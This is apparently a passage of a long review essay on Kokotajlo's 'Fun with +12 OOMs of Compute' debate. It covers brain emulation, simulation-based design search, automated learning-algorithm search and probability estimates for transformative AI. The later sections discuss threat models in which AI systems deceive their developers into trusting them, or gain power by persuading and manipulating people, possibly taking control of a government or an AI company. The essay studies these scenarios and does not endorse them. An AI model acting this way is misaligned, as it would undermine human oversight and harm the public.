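Neuromorph would copy the human brain, the one general intelligence that already exists. Researchers would scan a person's brain, build a simulation as close to the scan as possible, and fill in whatever the scan missed with random but biologically plausible details. Then they would run it for a simulated year. Kokotajlo expected gibberish at first, but he hoped that some versions would organize themselves, as a baby's brain does, and that a search over the filled-in details would improve on those.

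To price one brain he used the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how electrical currents across a neuron's membrane produce its spikes. A 2008 report on brain emulation put the cost at 1.2 million FLOP per second per neuron. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain:

1.2 × 10^6 × 8.6 × 10^10 ≈ 10^17 FLOP per second

A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so simulating a brain for a year takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which Kokotajlo rounded up to 10^25. He then allowed 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains, or 10^10 brains. At 10^25 FLOP each, they use the full 10^35 FLOP, though the unrounded figure gives about a third of that.

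Kokotajlo's arithmetic describes selection over generations, although he called the search stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. Selection provides much less information than gradient descent. If each generation keeps only the best of its 100,000 brains, the choice provides about 17 bits (2^17 is roughly 100,000). Over 100,000 generations that is 1.7 million bits, or around 200 kilobytes, while the human genome holds 750 million bytes. Kokotajlo argued that the search space can't be very big because the genome has little room for complicated wiring instructions, but even a space thousands of times smaller than the genome suggests could be too big for a search this crude. A better search would gain far more information per generation by using every brain's score, and the scan and the year of learning also supply information.

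The simulation may be more detailed than it needs to be. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy on the brain's computing power, for which he consulted more than 30 experts, centres on a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, with Neuromorph's figure at the top. One of those experts, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, thought that much simpler "integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up incoming signals and spike when the total crosses a threshold, would be adequate. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019), he compared the brain to a car, whose bolts must be matched exactly in a repair but needn't be copied when building a new car. He did think that the timing of individual spikes matters.

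If Zador is right, Neuromorph could try far more candidates. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019). He said that modellers choose a measure of how closely a simulated neuron should match a real one, then use it both to fit the model and to grade it, so they learn little about whatever the measure leaves out. He also said the field was very far from being able to test how much detail simulating a whole human brain requires.

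### The worm that nobody had copied

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why anybody should expect this to work on people when it had not worked on worms. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped how they connect. Simulating one worm for a day at Kokotajlo's price, with 100 generations of 100 worms, would take:

302 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 86,400 × 100 × 100 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

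Shah estimated that cost at about $3. As far as he knew, nobody had built a simulated worm as capable as a real one, and a shortage of compute could hardly be the reason.

His search is much smaller than Neuromorph's, though, testing 10,000 worms rather than ten billion brains. Ten billion worm-days would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as training GPT-3, and cost $3 million at the same rate. Few people would want to pay that much to simulate worms, so the absence of a $3 million attempt is much weaker evidence than the absence of a $3 one.

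Kokotajlo conceded that Neuromorph was the least likely of his five designs to succeed, but he gave it better than even odds. His main reply to doubts was that it does not aim to copy anyone. He would be extremely surprised if the result were recognisably the person in the scanner, and mildly surprised if it seemed human at all. He pictured early generations that had plenty of glitches but worked about as well as ordinary neural networks of the same size, and later ones that rediscovered some evolved solutions and bypassed others.

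He also suspected that worms are harder to simulate per neuron than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could give each one its own instructions. A human genome is far too small to do that for 86 billion neurons, so it has to rely on general rules. Shah doubted that anyone could settle such a question by reasoning. Perhaps worm genes mostly fix the number and layout of the neurons, which a programmer can simply copy, while human genes encode useful assumptions about the world, which nobody knows how to write down. He pointed out that the search would cost only $300 even if worms were a hundred times harder.

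Shah replied that he wasn't asking for an upload either, just something about as impressive as a worm. Researchers had evidently thought of searching, because the blog post he had linked to described a 2005 project in which Suzuki and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find settings that made a simulated worm behave somewhat like a real one. Kokotajlo thought this might already count as success for his purposes, depending on how wormlike the behaviour was. Neither had read the research closely, and they didn't pursue the question further.

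Shah's deeper objection was that the plan leaves many choices open, such as how to connect the neurons, which of them receive input and in what form, which hormones to include, and whether the brain should resemble a baby's or an adult's. If hormones matter, the simulation may need a whole body, which would take much more compute. Making a few of these choices arbitrarily would probably produce gibberish forever, and searching over all of them would exhaust the compute budget. He added that rebutting each example would not change his mind, because he expected the plan to fail on details that people discover only by trying.

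Kokotajlo answered that neural networks "want to work", meaning that many different arrangements learn something useful. He thought the search would at least find something like an ordinary network, since those are simple. This makes total failure less likely, but it also makes Neuromorph somewhat less valuable as insurance. If the fallback is an ordinary network that takes much more compute, the design helps only where the search finds something better.

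Simulations published since 2021 support Kokotajlo more than the evidence available then did. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published a model of *C. elegans* in which 136 detailed neurons drove a simulated body towards food in the worm's usual zigzag. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole adult fruit-fly brain, with more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons connected according to a complete wiring map. By activating the model's sugar-tasting neurons, they correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help to start feeding. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues came closest to Kokotajlo's recipe. They built a network from the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, treated the neurons' unknown properties as adjustable numbers, and trained it to detect motion in video. Many of its simulated neurons ended up responding much as the real ones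 do.

So optimisation can fill in some of the biology missing from a wiring map, at least for a circuit with a known job. None of these models reproduces an animal's full range of behaviour or the way it learns over its life, and learning is what Neuromorph needs most. Understanding a circuit is a separate problem from building one that works. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* quotes an account of the few dozen neurons that drive a lobster's stomach, which biologists have still not fully explained after decades of study.

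Neuromorph also needs a brain scan, and the scenario improves computers but not scanning technology. Scanning has since become much cheaper. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. One reason is a polymer that swells tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that ordinary light microscopes can trace the connections between neurons. A human brain has around a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's.

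### Building one detailed brain

Nathan Helm-Burger, a former neuroscientist, thought existing brain models would be enough without Kokotajlo's enormous search. In *What more compute does for brain-like models*, a reply to Shah, he estimated the compute needed to train a model of half a human neocortex, or about 13 billion neurons, for 15 simulated years. The neocortex is the large outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract reasoning. He chose half because children who have a hemisphere surgically removed can recover close to normal abilities.

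His least compute-intensive option was a network of simplified spiking neurons, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, plus perhaps another factor of ten for biology that the simplification leaves out. His estimate looks too low. The benchmark he used took 1,000 seconds on a graphics card to simulate 20 million neurons for one second. At the card's peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, half a neocortex would take roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times his figure but still a tiny fraction of 10^35 FLOP.

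He had much more faith in Blue Brain, a Swiss project that simulated rodent cortex in extreme detail, with about 20,000 differential equations per neuron. He used its supercomputer benchmarks to calculate that simulating one neuron for one second of biological time takes 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP, about three billion times the Hodgkin-Huxley figure. Simulating 13 billion neurons for 15 years would then take about 2 × 10^34 FLOP.

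| Simulation | Simulated time | FLOP per run | Runs in 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1 year | 3 × 10^24 | 30 billion |
| Half a neocortex, simple spiking neurons | 15 years | 4 × 10^27 | 25 million |
| Half a neocortex, Blue Brain detail | 15 years | 2 × 10^34 | 4 or 5 |

Four or five runs leave almost no room for trial and error, so the model would have to be nearly right from the start. Even one run could go well over the budget, because human neurons have more connections than rodent neurons, and Helm-Burger guessed that the extra connections could raise the compute required by somewhat less than a factor of 100 in the worst case. However, his compute estimate counts the full capacity of a supercomputer running inefficient software, and he called it a wasteful upper bound. Faster software might reduce it by several orders of magnitude.

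Helm-Burger was 95% confident that Blue Brain with a trillion times more compute would produce a general intelligence, and gave the simpler models about 5% each. He had read many of the project's papers and believed that it had captured every detail that could matter. Shah predicted that it would not work. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced either, although he would have gained from agreeing, and asked for a list of ways it could fail, with a probability for each. Helm-Burger replied that he had not thought hard about that, so his 95% reflects his trust in the project's biology more than the chance that the whole plan would work. Shah's questions about inputs and bodies also apply here, especially to a neocortex cut off from the older parts of the brain that supply drives and emotions.

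### Skunkworks

For Skunkworks, Kokotajlo pointed to an antenna that flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 spacecraft in 2006. A program generated antenna shapes, predicted the performance of each by simulation, and repeatedly altered the best. A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. Each spacecraft carried two antennas, and in tests on a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency. Replacing one with an evolved antenna raised this to 80%, and replacing both raised it to 93%. The evolved design also took about three person-months instead of five and had fewer parts.

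Kokotajlo split his extra factor of 10^12 in compute into two factors of a million. Engineers would spend a million times more compute on each simulation, and a search would test a million designs, with 1,000 variations in each of 1,000 generations. OmegaStar, if it existed, might design and test more intelligently. He imagined using this approach for things like rocket engines, where SpaceX already used simulation to save on prototypes.

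A million times more compute would make the grid in many simulations only about 30 times finer in each direction. These simulations divide space into a grid and time into steps. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many cells, and often twice as many time steps, so the compute required rises by a factor of 16. The extra detail could still matter a great deal in turbulent flow, for example, where engineers use rough approximations because simulating the smallest eddies takes too much compute.

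Antennas are also an unusually favourable case. The equations for radio waves are very accurate, the part is small, and a team can test the winning design on a mock-up in a laboratory. Where a simulation is wrong, a search over a million designs is likely to find ones that score well only because of the errors.

Much of the aerospace commenter's work suffered from a lack of good experimental data rather than a lack of compute. One example was how liquid propellant sloshes in a tank in zero gravity. NASA ran into this problem when it was planning a Delta IV rocket launch in 2006 that called for an aggressive manoeuvre by the upper stage. Its engineers found that nobody knew how good the available predictions of the propellant's motion were, because there was so little test data. When engineers can't predict the motion, they may load extra propellant and helium as a precaution. A faster computer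 can't replace the experiments, which have to record the motion of both vehicle and liquid precisely in conditions that are hard to create on the ground.

Of the five designs, Skunkworks has the most plausible search, but its results are the hardest to predict. More compute can replace some experiments, since a simulation that works from basic physical laws relies less on approximations fitted to measurements. It still needs the properties of real materials and the tank's initial state, and someone has to check its accuracy. Kokotajlo agreed that gaps in the understanding of real physics could undermine Skunkworks. He argued that simulations are already accurate enough to be useful, so a trillion times more compute should make them more useful, but he did not know whether they would be useful enough to change the world.

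### Searching for better learning algorithms

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objected in the comments that people should also consider using this much compute to search for better ways of learning, not only to train larger neural networks. Researchers already had several methods for doing this on a small scale. In neural architecture search, a program tries different network designs, and in meta-learning, an outer training process adjusts how an inner one learns. Krueger also cited Jeff Clune's work on algorithms that would generate AI systems largely on their own.

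Krueger argued by analogy with image recognition, where systems that learned their own features overtook systems whose features programmers had chosen by hand. He expected learned learning algorithms to overtake hand-designed ones in the same way, perhaps by a wide margin. The limit of this process is fully automated research, which could run many orders of magnitude faster than research in which people have to type in each experiment.

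Kokotajlo asked Krueger to flesh the idea out into a sixth design, and Krueger replied with reasons and reading but no plan or estimate of the compute needed. Training one candidate at the scale of GPT-3 takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so 10^35 FLOP would be enough to train roughly 300 billion candidates. Researchers could instead test a million candidates at 10^29 FLOP each to see whether an improvement still helps at large scale. This matters because Krueger estimates that 99% of published improvements make little difference in practice or at scale. Scoring is also easier than in the search over bureaucracies because researchers can measure how fast each candidate learns a varied set of tasks, though they still have to choose tasks that represent the abilities they want.

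Another commenter suggested that more compute could remove a bottleneck in meta-learning. To improve a learning rule, the outer process must calculate how changing the rule would alter every correction the inner process makes. Doing this exactly involves second-order gradients, which take so much compute that most methods ignore them or approximate them crudely. At least one experiment had found impressive gains from including them. The commenter, who claimed no expertise, wondered whether enough compute might advance meta-learning as it had advanced deep learning around 2012.

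How much the search could find depends on how good the algorithms of 2020 already were. Krueger gave only about a 15% chance that they were close to the best possible. If they were, the search would find little, but making networks larger would be more likely to work because no fundamental breakthrough would be needed. His proposal is therefore most valuable in the same situation as Crystal Nights, where ordinary networks lack something important. The search takes much less compute to test than Crystal Nights, because a researcher can try a new learning algorithm on a laptop, while a new species has to be run in a simulated world.

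## Judging whether such a system would transform the world

Even if all five designs train as planned, someone still has to explain how the results would change the world, and *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* has very little on this. Kokotajlo wrote that when he pictured the five projects, each seemed likely to produce something transformative within five years, and perhaps immediately. He asked readers to picture them too and see whether they had the same reaction.

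### Inputs without outcomes

Nostalgebraist praised the question of what could be built with a given compute budget but found Kokotajlo's answers much less convincing. The examples list what goes into each project, such as parameters, programs and generations, and leave readers to infer that so much effort must produce something extraordinary. Everyone already knew that the budget was a trillion times larger, and the examples were supposed to support the inference from that to extraordinary results.

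Nostalgebraist thought the problem was easiest to see in Skunkworks, the automated search over engineering designs. He wanted to know what engineers could make with better simulations and more designs to test. He thought one sentence saying the compute would presumably be useful for simulations could replace the whole example.

Kokotajlo did suggest some outcomes. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently been very successful at predicting the shapes of proteins, so he thought Skunkworks might help to design nanomachines. He thought it might also make weapons of mass destruction easier for small countries and private groups to build. But he wasn't sure that Skunkworks would be a big deal, and he gave no reason to think that designing nanomachines would take a million times more simulation rather than, say, a thousand times more or a better theory.

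Amp(GPT-7), the giant language model with an evolved library of programs, has the same problem. Nostalgebraist asked what its 50,000 generations of selection would achieve that 1,600 would not, and whether even 50,000 would be enough. Nobody can answer these questions without some idea of how ability grows with the number of generations.

### The Amp that somebody could have built in 2020

He also asked why, if evolving programs that call a language model is such a good use of compute, nobody had already tried it with GPT-3. The project would be much smaller, but GPT-3 is much smaller than GPT-7 and was still worth training. He suggested a test with 1,600 programs, 1,600 generations and 10,000 calls to the model in each run, which would use about as much compute as training GPT-3 had.

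One answer is that it would have cost more than he thought. He equated 10,000 calls with one subjective day, but at a call per second a day has 86,400, and further on he gives the number as 100,000. The higher number fits his budget, since it brings the total to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP by Kokotajlo's method. But that method has the same two mistakes as the sum for GPT-7. With the rate for running a model, and 10,000 calls of 1,000 tokens each, the search takes:

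1,600 × 1,600 × 10^4 × 10^3 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 2 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The costs below use Cotra's price for AlphaStar, about a million dollars for 10^23 FLOP.

| Programs × generations | Calls per run | Tokens per call | Search, FLOP | Compared with training GPT-3 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 × 1,600 | 10,000 | 1 | 9 × 10^21 | 3% | $90,000 |
| 1,600 × 1,600 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 × 10^24 | 28 times | $90 million |
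| 1,600 × 1,600 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 9 × 10^25 | 280 times | $900 million |
| 300 × 300 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 × 10^23 | the same | $3 million |

Few organisations in 2020 would have spent $90 million on such a speculative experiment. The $3 million version was affordable, so we need to explain why nobody had run it. However, OpenAI had released GPT-3 less than a year before Kokotajlo's post, and hardly anyone outside the company could have run GPT-3 on that scale. The lack of attempts is therefore weak evidence that the idea was bad.

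Nostalgebraist's question about what the larger version would add is harder to answer. Part of the answer may be reliability. If a program needs 100 steps in a row to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. With the weakest of these models, most generations of 1,600 programs would contain no successes for selection to copy, while a more reliable model would produce many. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real programs can check their work and a good scoring rule would reward partial success. Still, a large Amp could succeed where a small one fails completely.

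This helps Kokotajlo's argument, but it makes GPT-7's quality much more important than the 50,000 generations. An answer to nostalgebraist would have to estimate how often a model of a given size gets a step right and how many steps a valuable piece of work takes, and Kokotajlo's post doesn't include either estimate.

### What Kokotajlo said in reply

Kokotajlo largely accepted the criticism. He said he had described how the systems were trained and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The post was already long, and he had hoped people would object to particular designs so that he could answer in the comments. He had also thought it unwise to argue forcefully in public that designs for very powerful AI would work. Nostalgebraist had said he would love to read a version focused on outcomes, and Kokotajlo said he would too. He would have been even happier to read an explanation of why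 none of the five designs would work, because he would have learned something new.

Kokotajlo was more candid with Joe Carlsmith, admitting that he had not spelled out the arguments anywhere, even to his own satisfaction, and that he might be overrating them. Carlsmith had written the Open Philanthropy report on the brain's computing power and a later one on the dangers of AI, which Kokotajlo had reviewed.

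Kokotajlo's outline for Carlsmith starts from measured trends in how larger models had been improving on many tests. Extending those trends to the size of OmegaStar or GPT-7 gives impressive scores. Larger models had also gained abilities that the trends didn't measure, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. He expected these abilities to grow and new ones to appear, so the real systems would be more broadly capable than the trends suggested. He also told nostalgebraist that AlphaStar was superhuman at StarCraft, so OmegaStar should be superhuman at every game. But "superhuman" overstates AlphaStar's ability, because opponents could sometimes trick it into repeating a stupid mistake. Even a system that won every game would not necessarily be able to build or sell anything.

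Carlsmith agreed that the trends would probably continue for a while, but he doubted that good scores would bring the ability to make and carry out plans. He pointed to DeepMind's report on Gopher, a language model larger than GPT-3, which found that extra size helped less with mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, and sometimes didn't help at all. He noted that other results on mathematics were more encouraging, and later models did become very good at it. That progress doesn't resolve his doubt about plans, because even excellent test scores don't measure how well a system would handle work that nobody has broken into test questions.

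They also discussed whether the same reasoning would have misled people in earlier decades. Large numbers have always sounded impressive, so a forecaster in 2010 might have felt just as confident about what a trillion times more compute could do. Kokotajlo thought it would not have misled them. If he had sent a description of Amp(GPT-7) back to 2010, experts would have said that it probably couldn't even write grammatical English, and they might have wondered why he kept mentioning its size, because they had no trend to extend. This is a good defence of OmegaStar and Amp, which enlarge systems that people had watched improve with size. Kokotajlo conceded that it does not work well for Neuromorph or Skunkworks, which someone could have proposed in almost the same words years earlier.

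Comparisons with animals did not settle much either. Kokotajlo asked how many chimpanzees breeders would need to produce another species as intelligent as ours. He would take an answer below a trillion as a sign that Crystal Nights, the rerun of evolution, would work if it started with something about as clever as a chimpanzee. He thought OmegaStar would arguably be that clever, and expected it to seem much cleverer in conversation. Carlsmith replied that GPT-3 would plausibly seem cleverer in conversation too, since chimpanzees can't talk. He also thought that starting at a chimpanzee's level assumed much of the problem was already solved. They eventually agreed that GPT-3 is better than a chimpanzee in some ways and worse in others, so an easy path from chimpanzees to human intelligence would not imply an easy path from GPT-3 or OmegaStar.

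### How a game player could run part of an economy

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI governance, liked Kokotajlo's way of forecasting and accepted that people could do remarkable things with 10^35 FLOP, but he couldn't see how OmegaStar or GPT-7 would transform anything. He wanted to know the mechanism partly because, without it, nobody can judge whether a similar system trained with 10^30 FLOP would be transformative too.

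Kokotajlo answered that both would be APS systems, the term in Carlsmith's report on AI dangers for systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms people at tasks that confer power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. It makes and follows plans, and it understands what it would gain from power over people. Kokotajlo expected these systems to automate a significant fraction of the economy and speed up AI research considerably, once the systems, their variants and the things they built were widely deployed. He also thought they could deceive their developers into trusting them.

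As he acknowledged, this was only a brief answer, and it mostly describes the outcome in more detail. Stein-Perlman said that he didn't really disagree but would struggle to tell a story in which OmegaStar did any of this. He was deeply uncertain about how far it would pursue goals at all. Kokotajlo agreed that writing such a story would be valuable and said he hadn't made it a priority. Instead he offered four questions that anyone could ask about a design:

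1. What skills would combine to make such a system?
2. Does the training reward those skills, so that a network that develops them scores better?
3. Is the model big enough to develop them in principle?
4. Does it train for long enough that it probably will in practice?

Kokotajlo didn't work through an example, but there is enough information about OmegaStar to try one. For the first question, he listed agency, reasoning and situational awareness, and perhaps persuasion, deception and hacking. Situational awareness means knowing what one is and what situation one is in, such as being a program running in a company's data centre. A system meant to do paid work would also need professional knowledge, such as how to write software or read a contract.

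OmegaStar has the most trouble with the second question. Games reward planning, managing scarce resources and reacting to opponents, and some reward bluffing. Hardly any reward knowledge of contract law, and none rewards a network for knowing that it is a network. Most of what OmegaStar needs would have to come from the extra training that Kokotajlo added because he had compute to spare. Predicting the text of the internet rewards knowledge of law, programming and AI companies. Training on this text would use only a tiny part of the compute but provide most of the commercially useful knowledge. Chatting with billions of people to keep them engaged rewards persuasion, although it may also reward flattery.

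Even then, nothing in the plan rewards OmegaStar for finishing a useful job. It would learn to act in games and to predict descriptions of work, and would have to combine the two. Developers could use the hypothetical's five years to train it further on real tasks, but this would be a substantial addition to the design.

Size is much less of a problem, since OmegaStar has about as many parameters as a brain has synapses, and nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. A parameter may do less than a synapse, but this is a weak reason to call the model too small.

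Whether the system trains long enough depends on the skill. By the scaling law in Cotra's report, the 30,000 games provide about a thirteenth of the experience that such a large network could use, which is a moderate shortfall. Skills with slow feedback are a bigger problem, because training compute grows in proportion to the horizon, the delay before feedback shows how well the network has done. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, and the midpoint of its range of horizons, on a logarithmic scale, is about nine hours. This means 10^35 FLOP is enough to train a brain-sized network with a horizon of a little over a day. A one-year horizon would take about 3 × 10^37 FLOP.

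OmegaStar therefore seems able to learn the component skills of many jobs, but it isn't clear that it could run a long project. How much this matters depends on whether learning long-term planning requires long training.

### Plans with a billion steps

Another commenter argued that OmegaStar as described falls far short of what it would need to seize power. A game of StarCraft takes perhaps a thousand actions. Winning a war could take billions, and at every step a system would have to interpret far more information than StarCraft shows on the screen. It would therefore need to learn from tens of thousands of "games", each as long and complicated as a war. The commenter thought that each of these differences would add a few orders of magnitude to the compute estimate, bringing it closer to those in Cotra's report.

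At one action per second, a thousand actions take 17 minutes, the bottom of Cotra's medium-horizon range, and a billion take about 32 years, the top of her long-horizon range. If training compute rose in proportion to the horizon, OmegaStar would need a million times more, or about 3 × 10^40 FLOP, even without allowing for richer input. In the comments under *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo said that his argument would have worked almost as well with ten extra orders of magnitude as with twelve. That leaves room for a correction of about a hundredfold, far less than a millionfold.

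The full correction is almost certainly too large, though, because it sets the horizon length equal to the length of the task. OpenAI's Dota player did well with a horizon about a tenth as long as a typical game. Generals also learn to plan wars without fighting thousands of them from start to finish.

Kokotajlo expected OmegaStar to get a long way towards billion-step plans "for free" by learning many games of a thousand steps each. That depends on how well skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, which could change the compute needed by a factor of about 150,000 in Cotra's simple model.

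The way people learn offers some support for the bet. They learn to manage long projects by doing shorter ones and hearing how other people's projects turned out, without having to practise a thirty-year career repeatedly. OmegaStar would read plenty of such accounts. But people may also be born with helpful instincts that evolution refined over many lifetimes, and Cotra's genome anchor, with horizons of up to 32 years, includes compute for that refinement. Success is also unusually clear in games. A company can spend a year on a product that nobody wants without receiving any signal as plain as losing a game. A network trained on short games might become excellent at every stage of a project and still fail to detect that the project is a mistake. Kokotajlo later estimated a chance of about 10% that long-horizon training would prove necessary.

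He rejected the correction for richer input, arguing that OmegaStar wouldn't need to control robots. It could act through text and conversation, which contain far less data per second than a camera feed. The commenter pointed out that it might still need a detailed model of the physical world to plan well, even if other people carried out the plans. That depends on the work, since a program that designs software doesn't need such a model, but one that directs an army probably does, unless it leaves the details to human officers.

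Kokotajlo also thought the commenter had set the bar for gaining power too high. Politicians, chief executives, cult leaders and warlords mostly get what they want by convincing other people to do it. A persuasive enough AI could gain power the same way, with its followers performing most of the billion steps. The AI would take fewer actions itself, but this may not shorten the plan much. Cult leaders and politicians usually need years to build a following, and they have to keep supporters loyal and rivals divided the whole time. The AI might be faster because it would have advantages such as being able to talk to millions of people at once.

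The commenter thought that the points about robots and persuasion supported Kokotajlo's case better than the hope that OmegaStar would learn long plans from short games. On this reading, the danger comes from a fairly narrow AI that is very good at a few things that matter. Kokotajlo accepted this if people wanted to call such a system narrow, and he tentatively endorsed the commenter's summary of their disagreement. The commenter still suspected that OmegaStar would be more than a fancy game player and might be good at manipulating people. They thought Kokotajlo had a strong case that something dramatic would happen and a weaker one that AI would take over.

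### What counts as transforming the world

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different outcomes in mind. Kokotajlo's question is about transformative AI, which means a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and automating "a significant fraction of the economy" may not meet that standard. Suppose that output requires a fixed mix of tasks and that AI does half of them for free. People can then move to the other half, and output at most doubles. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output can rise at most tenfold. Real economies can shift towards whatever has become cheaper, so the limits are looser, but manual work would still limit output without capable robots. OmegaStar alone seems unlikely to meet the standard. Amp is more promising because it starts from language and can use other software, though it needs a way to score useful work, which Kokotajlo never specified.

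Automated AI research is an easier target. It happens on computers, so it hardly needs robots. Many experiments give a result within hours or days, especially in a world with a trillion times more compute, and that is close to the horizon that 10^35 FLOP allows. Researchers can also measure whether a new training method works, so Amp's search would have a result to select for. A system that was very good at this research and poor at everything else could still lead to a transformation by designing successors that do the rest. Kokotajlo's answer to Stein-Perlman allowed for this route, since he included variants of the systems and things they built. The route depends on whether much better algorithms exist and whether the successors arrive soon enough to count.

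Kokotajlo cared most about a point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. He expected it within a few years of transformative AI, probably before, and gave basically the same answer for both. But the two require different abilities. An AI could cause a point of no return by using persuasion to gain control of a government or a leading AI company, even if factories and farms carried on as before. People might also stay in charge while an AI that didn't seek power ran half the world's offices and transformed the economy. Cotra's requirements distribution covers only economic transformation, so someone convinced that OmegaStar could gain power through persuasion, but doubtful that it could do much else, has little reason to shift its median.

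## Putting a probability on 10^35 FLOP being enough

All five designs have serious problems, but Kokotajlo's argument requires only that one of the designs works, or some other project that he didn't think of. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagined all five running at once and, by his own reasoning, arrived at a 99% probability of transformative AI. He lowered this to 90% to allow for unknown problems and for the judgement of people who disagreed with him.

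Kokotajlo could be 99% confident that at least one of the five projects would succeed while having real doubts about each. If the projects succeed or fail independently, each needs only a 60% chance of success, because the chance that all five fail is then 0.4^5, or about 1%. He gave better than even odds even to Neuromorph, the design he trusted least.

Going from 99% to 90% makes failure ten times as likely, but it is still a fairly small concession to other people's views. A weighted average of Kokotajlo's 99% and Cotra's 50% equals 90% when Kokotajlo's figure gets about 82% of the weight. Kokotajlo considered Cotra's report the best writing on the subject that he knew of.

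### How the answer became 80%

Kokotajlo later talked to several people whose answers were below 80%, and posted a revised estimate with his reasons.

He first considered whether the scaling trends might break. The GPT models had improved steadily so far, but they could level off, as he thought an older kind of language network, the LSTM, arguably had. He put the chance of this at 20% over the next six orders of magnitude, and thought it would then be about 80% likely to sink Amp(GPT-7) and probably OmegaStar too. These multiply to 16%, and he used 15%. His comment attaches the 15% to "Crystal Nights and OmegaStar", but he had just said that scaling laws don't seem to affect Crystal Nights, so he presumably meant Amp. He gave a separate 30% chance that none of the other routes would work either:

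0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

That leaves 95.5%. He then took off 10% for the possibility that transformative AI needs long-horizon training. In that case 10^35 FLOP might buy "some really cool chatbots" and nothing transformative. He kept this low because the requirement would have to apply to evolved creatures and to programs built around a language model, as well as to ordinary networks. He took off another 5% for unknown problems:

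0.955 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.82

Kokotajlo called this 80%. He added that somebody could fairly easily persuade him to raise the 15% to 40%. That change would leave 88% after the first step and make the final answer about 75%.

There is good reason to move at least part of the way towards 40%, because his 20% chance of a broken trend covers only the six orders of magnitude he thought mattered most for predicting dates, and the question concerns 12. If the trend is as likely to break in the second six as in the first, the chance over all 12 is 36%. The 15% then becomes 29%, and the final answer becomes 78%.

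The 5% for unknown problems also looks low. Kokotajlo included a shortage of training data in it, which is a known problem, so less than 5% is left for unknown ones.

### Routes that fail together

Having several routes raises confidence only if one can succeed where the others fail. Suppose that each of five routes has an independent 50% chance. At least one then works 97% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 35% chance of some obstacle that blocks every route, and that the 50% chances apply only if it is absent:

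0.65 × (1 − 0.5^5) ≈ 0.63

A sixth route would raise this to 64%, but even a hundred routes could not raise it above 65%. The only way to become much more confident is to find out whether the obstacle exists.

Kokotajlo's revision allows for some of this. The 10% for long-horizon training covers an obstacle shared by all the routes. He also gives a 30% chance that the remaining designs all fail, whereas three independent designs with even odds would all fail only 12.5% of the time. But in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Joe Carlsmith's collection of comments on his report about the dangers of AI, Kokotajlo agreed that Neuromorph and Skunkworks add little probability to the total. Crystal Nights then has to provide most of the remaining 70%, and it has to use about three million times less compute than evolution did.

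The table shows how the final probability changes with less confidence in these backup routes. Every row keeps Kokotajlo's deductions of 10% and 5%.

| Chance that Amp and OmegaStar both fail | Chance that the other routes then fail too | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 82% |
| 15% | 60% | 78% |
| 40% | 30% | 75% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 100% | 51% |

In the last row, anything that makes the two enlarged networks fail also makes everything else fail. The answer is then almost exactly Cotra's, even though 40% is a figure Kokotajlo said he could easily come to accept. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from how much the backup routes add to the probability.

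The most worrying shared obstacle is probably scoring. OmegaStar learns from game scores, and Amp, Crystal Nights and Neuromorph all depend on ranking candidates by how well they perform. If researchers can't find a score that is quick to compute and also tracks general competence, all four projects will produce systems that excel at their tests but aren't much use elsewhere. This is less of a problem for Skunkworks because engineers know what they want from a rocket engine, though its simulations still have to be accurate.

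An anonymous commenter under Kokotajlo's post suggested another obstacle. The commenter argued that expecting intelligence to follow from enough compute is like expecting anyone who has a games console's hardware to have the best games it could run. In the commenter's view, the brain has many regions that work by different rules, and the genome supplies complicated instincts from the start, so somebody would have to build a comparable system layer by layer. The commenter thought that two extra orders of magnitude might be enough hardware, but that the design work was the real difficulty. Kokotajlo replied that there are ways to transformative AI other than copying the brain. Automated search is supposed to do the design work, so this obstacle blocks every route only if the search fails too. That is why a good way of scoring designs matters so much.

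The five estimates also all come from one person's sense of how hard AI is. If that sense is too optimistic, all five are too high, even if the projects share no technical weakness.

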